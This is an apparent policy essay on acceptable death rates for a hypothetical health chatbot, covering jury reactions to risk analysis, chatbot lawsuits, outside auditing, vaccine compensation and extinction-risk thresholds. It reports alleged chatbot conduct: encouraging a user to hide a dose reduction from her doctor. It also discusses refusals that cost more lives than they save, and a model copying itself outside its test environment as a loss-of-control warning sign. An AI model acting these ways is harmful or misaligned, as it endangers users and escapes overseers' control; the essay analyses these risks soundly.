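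In an early abstract, Viscusi wrote that an analysis also made people more likely to punish the company, but in the published abstract he wrote only that a sound analysis did not make them less likely to do so.

The company in the first row did no analysis and had one of the best safety records in its class, but 85% of participants still wanted to punish it. In another version, each life would have cost only $1 million to save, which made the company's decision much harder to defend. Support for punishment rose to 92%, but the median award stayed at $1 million.

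The jurors who punished the third company may have had a point. The Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, or $142 million for ten lives. At that value, the change would be worth making unless its cost had more than tripled since the experiment. The company used the official figure of its day, but the jurors apparently felt it was too low, and that is closer to the government's view now.

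In the last row, participants also read that earlier analyses had led the company to fit stronger doors and stability controls, and that it had chosen other changes that might save more lives for less money. With about a hundred people in a group, the drop from 85% to 76% could be chance. The gap between 89% and 76% in the second experiment is less likely to be. Explanation therefore seems to help, but it only brought the median award back down to the level for a company that had done no analysis. Viscusi (2002) also tested model instructions meant to lead jurors to economically efficient awards, and found that mock jurors could not or would not follow them.

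### Mistakes or values

Viscusi suggests that the company's own figure acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. If the company valued a life at $3 million, jurors who wanted it to take more care had to choose a bigger number. He thinks the hostility comes partly from hindsight. At trial, jurors compare a particular dead person with a few dollars' worth of parts, whereas the company knew only probabilities when it decided.

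In a case about a passenger hurt when somebody pressed an escalator's stop button, federal judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that the injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability", but jurors never see the people the button has protected. In a trial over one of the health chatbot's ten victims, jurors likewise wouldn't see the 40 people it saved, and the developer probably couldn't name any of them.

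MacCoun doubts that hindsight bias explains Viscusi's results. Hindsight bias is the error of overestimating how likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, once you know it happened. Everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew that people had died, so this knowledge can't explain why some groups made larger awards than others. Viscusi also had no evidence that participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. He varied the company's reason for not spending the money. MacCoun therefore raises the possibility that risk analysts and ordinary people disagree more deeply about what makes someone blameworthy.

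The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied "taboo trade-offs", in which someone weighs a sacred value such as a life against money. He and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People thought worse of the administrator if he deliberated for a long time, even if he then saved the boy. When he had to choose between two boys who both needed the operation, long deliberation made him look better.

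A carmaker that does a careful analysis is like the administrator who thinks for a long time about money. This could explain why Viscusi's participants punished companies more for doing the analysis than for skipping it. Tetlock's idea also fits the last row of the table, where the company could say that it had spent its money on saving other people. But that version changed several things at once, so it is not a clean test of the idea.

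If Tetlock is right, the health chatbot's developer should find it much easier to defend trading lives for other lives than trading lives for money. Answering dangerous questions is the first kind of trade, because it causes some deaths and prevents more. Rejecting safeguard B, which would save three people a year for $90 million, is the second. A jury could not tell from a single ceiling of six deaths how many of those deaths the developer accepted for the sake of other users and how many it accepted because preventing them cost too much.

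The experiments can't show what a real jury would award. Participants answered after reading a short description, without hearing witnesses or arguing with other jurors. MacCoun notes that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, and that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in actual trials. Judges can also cut awards, as they did for Ford and GM.

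Viscusi also tested private analyses that came out in court, so his experiments didn't measure how jurors would judge a company that announced its tolerance in advance. Jurors might think better of the company for telling its customers about the risk, or worse of it for publicly declaring that some deaths were acceptable.

### Silence and the ignition switch

A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude from these results that it should never write down how many deaths it expects. In Viscusi's experiment, the company that had done no analysis faced a median award of $1 million, and the one that had followed government practice faced $10 million. The law is partly inconsistent on this point. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, two weeks before Grimshaw's case went to the jury, California's Supreme Court issued a ruling that encouraged manufacturers to weigh a design's benefits against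 its risks. Schwartz believed that many companies were still reluctant to do so because jurors found it unconscionable.

Viscusi thinks this fear contributed to a later disaster at GM. The ignition switch in some of its small cars could slip out of position during driving, which cut the power and could stop the airbags from inflating. In 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not recall the cars until 2014. GM blamed the switch for 13 deaths, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. At the VSL of the time, $9.1 million, preventing even 13 deaths was worth $118 million, so the recall would have been justified.

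Viscusi found no sign that GM had ever done this calculation. Its staff were told to avoid words such as "safety", "defect" and "deathtrap" in reports, and officials had classified the faulty switch as a customer convenience issue. At meetings, managers gave what they called the "GM nod", agreeing that somebody should act while knowing that nobody would.

It is plausible that GM banned such words because it feared how they would sound in court. It is much less clear that fear of lawsuits caused the seven-year delay, and Viscusi concedes that the causal link is "not known". GM had other reasons to be slow. The cars were cheap models with thin margins, and the maximum fine for failing to report the defect was $35 million, about a third of the estimated cost of the recall. Viscusi's calculation also uses deaths that GM may not have known about in 2007.

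He argues that a company with only a one in ten chance of being caught should pay a penalty of ten times the value of the lives lost. For GM's 13 deaths, that would be $1.18 billion. A company that hid its deaths would then owe far more than one that reported them promptly.

### A legal safe harbour

Viscusi also proposes protecting companies that analyse risks properly. A company would have to follow the government's methods and use the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life (VSL). If it then rejected a safety feature that cost more than it was worth, plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis as evidence, but the company could use it in its defence. If the company left out a feature that was worth its cost, the analysis would not be protected.

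If a court applied this to the health chatbot's two safeguards, a developer that had done this analysis and still rejected Safeguard A, which is worth more than it costs, would have to let the jury see the analysis. The developer could reject Safeguard B, which costs more than it is worth, without having its analysis used against it. This distinction is sensible and would give companies a reason to find out which safeguards are worth buying.

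But the developer would supply most of the numbers. It could make A's costs appear to exceed its benefits by counting lost revenue as a cost, or by counting only the deaths it was sure about, and then keep the analysis from the jury. Viscusi suggests that carmakers could file their analyses with the Department of Transportation for review and approval. A chatbot developer would need an equivalent agency to check its estimates of deaths, which are much less certain than a carmaker's.

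MacCoun's criticism suggests that the safe harbour might also override jurors' moral judgement. Keeping risk analysis from jurors prevents an error if they punish it because they misjudge probabilities. But they may punish it because they think it wrong to trade lives for money, which is a moral question they are supposed to judge when they decide on punitive damages. The safe harbour would also work less well for a public commitment than for a private memo, because jurors might already have read about a published ceiling of ten deaths.

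### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over her death. 吕 (2026) reports in *31岁工程师听信ChatGPT减药建议后死亡，AI风险再受拷问* that Wan had epilepsy and worried that her medication would make it harder to find a job. Her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice about reducing the dose, reassured her when she described worrying symptoms and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctor. A medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found about a fifth of the minimum effective level of the drug in her body. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that the conversations involved an older model and that newer ones were better at recognising urgent situations.

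The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI is responsible. If the company had published a tolerance of one death per 100 million health conversations, the parents' lawyers could ask the jury whether their daughter was one of the deaths OpenAI had decided to accept. Even a published estimate can help a plaintiff. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning could support an argument that the company knew roughly how many people were in danger. That argument would be harder to make against a rival that published nothing.

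But a company that says nothing about deaths still produces other documents that can look worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) describes leaked documents about Meta training chatbots to message users first, to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The group, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, also cites an August 2025 Reuters report that an internal document setting rules for Meta's chatbots had allowed them to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages.

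That November, Reuters reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. Meta said the documents behind the report gave a selective view of its work against scams. The case concerned money, not deaths, but it illustrates how the public may read a written threshold. Lowering such a threshold would catch more fraudsters but also ban more honest advertisers. Even so, someone who had lost their savings to a scam could see the 95% threshold as permission to defraud people.

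Large punitive awards may also do little to deter companies that cannot pay them. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing claims that its products had contributed to several teenagers' suicides.

Avoiding a number may also protect AI developers less than it protected carmakers. GM could avoid creating a record of how many deaths it expected by never doing the calculation. A chatbot's developer often has records of the conversations and automatic warnings from the software that monitors them. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. A jury that saw such warnings could conclude that the company knew about the danger, even if it had never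 published a number.

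## Who should set the rate, and what a commitment would have to contain

A factory can promise to pollute less than its permit allows, but it can't issue its own permit. Similarly, the health chatbot's developer can promise to withdraw some of the chatbot's advice if deaths pass a certain number, but that promise doesn't give the developer permission to cause the deaths below that number. The people who may die include users who never agreed to the risk and pedestrians who have never opened the app.

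In other industries, the company that promises a level of safety does not decide alone whether that level is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration, not any aircraft maker, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for outside control of AI thresholds, arguing that food and drug companies are not the sole judges of their products' safety.

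### Companies, regulators, industry bodies and the public

The developer knows the most about how people use its product, but it also profits from a lenient rate. Newman and colleagues found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where to set a danger threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next.

An industry body could get rival developers to count deaths the same way, but its members would be tempted to choose a rate they could all already meet. Newman and colleagues also doubt that existing industry initiatives are independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all their funding.

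Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set limits on risk. A regulator can bind every company at once, and in a democracy it answers indirectly to the people at risk. It may know less than the companies about what their systems can do, but more about criminals and weak points in public infrastructure.

Regulators also disagree widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits on the chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British regulator accepted a yearly chance of one in a million for transporting dangerous substances. A Swiss regulator accepted only one in 100 billion for tunnels and fixed installations, which is 100,000 times stricter. The activities differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap. A chatbot available in both countries might face two very different limits.

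A public process could help with the non-technical part of the decision. Participants at a meeting on AI thresholds held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD acknowledged that such limits involve many value judgements. A numerical limit can hide these judgements, according to OECD.AI's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*. Most people couldn't estimate how many deaths a chatbot causes, but they can say whether a child's death should count for more than an adult's. A public process is also the only one of the four in which the pedestrians would speak for themselves.

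*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts for their views in autumn 2024. About 127 of them answered the question about who should set thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
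| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The experts objected to anyone, especially companies, having sole control. They agreed even more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). But most of the experts came from a network that advises the OECD on AI policy, and its members may be unusually inclined to favor panels. The survey also didn't include a question about whether thresholds were a good idea.

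For a health chatbot, the most sensible arrangement is for a regulator to set the limit after hearing from the public, the developer to promise a stricter one if it wishes, and a third party to count the harms. The experts were neutral about a similar arrangement, in which governments set outer bounds and companies choose their own thresholds within them.

### Going first

No regulator has set a limit on deaths from chatbots, so a developer that waits for one may wait for years. Koessler and colleagues want companies to start experimenting now. A society needs time to argue about how much a life is worth or how cautious to be. A later regulator could also build on the developer's definitions and counts.

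The first limit a developer announces could become the standard even if it is too high. California's legislators built on safety frameworks that companies had already written. If the health chatbot's developer announced a limit of 20 deaths when it could easily have achieved five, its rivals might copy the 20, and legislators might eventually write it into law. A developer that goes first should therefore give its limit an expiry date.

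The developer may also suffer for publishing its death rate. Suppose the rate alarms a fifth of its users, who switch to a rival that publishes nothing and causes twice as many deaths per user while preventing the same number. The deaths caused by the developer fall from 10 to 8 a year, but those caused by the rival rise by 4, so two more people die each year. Plaintiffs' lawyers can also show juries the developer's published rate, but they have no such figure from the rival.

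A developer could reduce this disadvantage by publishing its measured rate immediately and promising to accept a binding limit when its two largest rivals do. But either rival could then block the limit by refusing. A regulator could solve the problem by making every large developer publish on the same day, using the same definitions.

### A commitment for the health chatbot

The table shows a commitment that the health chatbot's developer could make. The developer would tolerate 10 deaths a year for now, or one per 2 million users, and accept a limit of 20, or one per million.

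| Part | What the developer promises | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | To count deaths within a year of the advice, including those of non-users. A death with a 40% chance of being the chatbot's fault counts as 0.4. | Choosing a convenient standard of proof afterwards |
| Denominator | To divide by people, not conversations, and publish the total too | Improving the rate by getting people to chat more |
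| Upper confidence bound | To pass only if the count rules out an average of 20 or more | Treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety |
| Minors | To close the service to minors if two die in a year | Hiding a high risk inside a low average |
| Bystanders | To suspend the type of advice involved if two non-users die in a year | Ignoring people who gain nothing from the chatbot |
| Outside counting | To give counters whom it did not choose access to conversations and let them publish | Marking its own work |
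| Falling limit | To lower the limit by about a fifth each year for two years | Settling for the current number of deaths |
| Consequence | To withdraw advice on medicines within a week of failing, until outside doctors approve its return | Paying a fee and carrying on |
| Compensation | To pay victims' families without making them prove fault | Leaving a few families to bear the cost of everyone's benefit |

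The developer would also publish the number of life-threatening and permanently disabling injuries, and set a limit on them once it had a year of figures.

The limit is double the tolerance because one year's count is weak evidence. If the developer had to rule out an average of 10 or more, a chatbot that averaged 10 would pass in only about 3% of years. The next table shows how a limit that starts at 20 would work, assuming the counters find every death and agree on its cause.

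| Year | Limit | Highest count that passes | Chance of passing if deaths average 10 | Chance of passing if deaths average 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 46% | 97% |
| 3 | 13 | 6 | 13% | 76% |

A developer that changed nothing would probably fail by the second year. A developer that halved the deaths by refusing the most dangerous questions would usually pass, but it would still have about a one in four chance of failing in the third year through bad luck. If that failure led it to withdraw advice that had been saving people, some of them would die. A regulator should therefore review the limit after the third year, before it falls further.

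This test doesn't work for minors, because there are too few of them. Even if none of a million minors died in a year, the true average could be as high as three deaths a year, which is three times the limit for users in general. The commitment therefore closes the service to minors if two or more die in a year. If minors were as safe as the average user, this would happen unnecessarily in about 9% of years. If the chatbot killed ten minors a year on average, the service would almost certainly close to them.

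How harms are counted matters more than any of these numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in early AI audits, developers often chose and paid the auditor, defined the scope, and could sometimes veto publication. One proposed remedy is for a regulator to keep a list of auditors and rotate them between companies.

Two teams working separately could also estimate how many deaths both had missed. Suppose one team finds six deaths and the other finds five, three of which are the same. The second team found half of the first team's six, so it probably finds about half of all deaths, which suggests a total of ten. Together the teams have found eight, so about two are missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate fish populations. The estimate would be rough with so few deaths, and too low if both teams missed some deaths for the same reason, for example because the user had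 told nobody about the chatbot.

### How the developer could still evade it

The developer could delete conversations after a day, citing users' privacy, and whoever counts the deaths would then find very few. Requiring the developer to keep conversations for a year would solve this, but would also preserve a large collection of people's most private worries, which hackers or governments might want.

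The developer could also split the service for minors into five apps. Five minors could then die each year, one per app, without triggering any app's limit. Koessler and colleagues observe that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer dangers. They give the example of American rocket launch regulators, who replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The developer's limits should likewise cover all its products together.

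Refusing more questions would also lower the count, even when the refusals led to more deaths than they prevented. The developer could publish an estimate of how many lives the refused answers would have saved, but outsiders would find that estimate even harder to check than the count of deaths.

Finally, the developer could cancel the whole commitment, as xAI did with its numerical limits. To make this harder, it could promise a year's notice before cancelling and put money for compensation in an irrevocable trust. But a company that controls its own promise can usually get out of it, so a regulator would eventually have to enforce the limit.

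### Paying for vaccine injuries

The United States accepts that vaccines will seriously injure a small number of people, and it pays them without requiring proof of fault. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, and officials feared shortages, so Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986.

An injured person files a claim against the government instead of suing the manufacturer. The programme has a table of injuries, each with a time limit. If someone has anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of certain vaccines, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. For injuries outside the table, claimants must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused them. Claimants in either case don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or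 that the manufacturer was careless.

The awards come from a tax on each vaccine dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Congress set the payment for a death at $250,000. In return, the law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that people can't sue them for failing to design a safer vaccine.

At $250,000 per death, the health chatbot's developer would pay $2.5 million a year, or 12.5 cents per user. Families would receive money much sooner than through a trial. But payments this low, like low court awards, would give the developer too little reason to buy safeguard A. A flat tax like the one on vaccines would be even worse, because the developer would pay the same amount however many people died.

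For each death, the developer could instead pay the value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, into a fund, which would make safeguard A worth buying. Part of the money could go to the families and the rest could pay for the outside counters. But higher payments would give the developer more reason to hide deaths.

A table of injuries would suit some chatbot deaths better than others. It could include a presumption that the chatbot was responsible when a user died within a day of taking a wrong dose the chatbot had recommended. Suicide is harder to cover this way, because about 2,000 of the chatbot's users would die by suicide each year even without it. If the presumption applied to every suicide by a user who had recently mentioned suicide to the chatbot, the scheme would compensate many families whose relatives the chatbot had not harmed. That might be acceptable if it spared the other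 families a trial, but those payments shouldn't count towards the limit on deaths.

Vaccine makers also get this legal protection only for products that the FDA has licensed and that the government recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women, so someone with the authority to accept the risk has already accepted it. A developer that chose its own acceptable number of deaths and then asked for the same protection would skip that step. Viscusi's proposed safe harbour for companies that analyse risks properly has a similar weakness unless a public agency approves the analysis.

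### A number for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants governments to limit much larger risks too. According to NDTV, he has asked them to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of another interview with him also gives the limit as a yearly one.

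With about 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction would mean 8 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than the health chatbot's. That figure excludes the future generations who would never be born, so the rate is less strict than it sounds.

Russell's number is also a judgement, not something he derives from nuclear safety. He makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although extinction would kill millions of times more people. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, an extinction limit with the same expected number of deaths would be about one in 80 trillion a year.

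Some people who work at AI companies think the actual risk is far higher. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of extinction brought the subject to wide public attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated 10% to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

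Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year. That is one million to ten million times Russell's limit, and about a hundred times the level Britain treats as unacceptable for someone living near a nuclear site. Even if Hubinger's estimate were 50 times too high, the risk would still exceed the British limit.

But these estimates are not measurements, and averaging them would be meaningless because they don't all describe the same event. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction within ten years. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, saw a "maybe 20 percent" chance that AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within one year.

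Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that the danger is undefined. He treats risk as the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value of what it threatens and by how vulnerable that is, and "AI" is too vague to be the hazard in that calculation. Ziosi and colleagues add that there are no historical data on people losing control of an AI system, and that a precise-looking figure can obscure how little anyone knows. Axios suggests that people inside an AI lab who say 10% may simply mean that they are enormously uncertain.

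Experience can't settle the matter either. Humanity would have to survive for about 300 million years before its record alone could show that the yearly chance of extinction is below one in 100 million.

Participants at the meeting on AI thresholds objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. But nuclear engineers could estimate the chance of a meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves failed. Nobody has comparable figures for the ways an AI system might escape human control.

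The mathematician Timothy Gowers recently joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the total risk, but nobody can measure a reduction of 0.1% either.

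Given this ignorance, whether developers may continue depends on who has the burden of proof. They may continue if critics must show that the risk is too high, because critics can't show that. They would have to stop if they must themselves show that the risk is below Russell's limit, which they can't do either. Putting the burden on developers is easier to defend, because nearly everyone who would die is a bystander who never agreed to the risk. But it could also halt safe work, and people might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

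Much of the health chatbot's commitment would be useless here. The developer would have no yearly count to compare with a limit, and after an extinction nobody would be left to compensate. A developer could still commit to stopping when it sees a specific warning sign, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer during a test. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could require the company to notify a regulator with the power to veto its plans. The regulator would then decide whether work on that model could resume.
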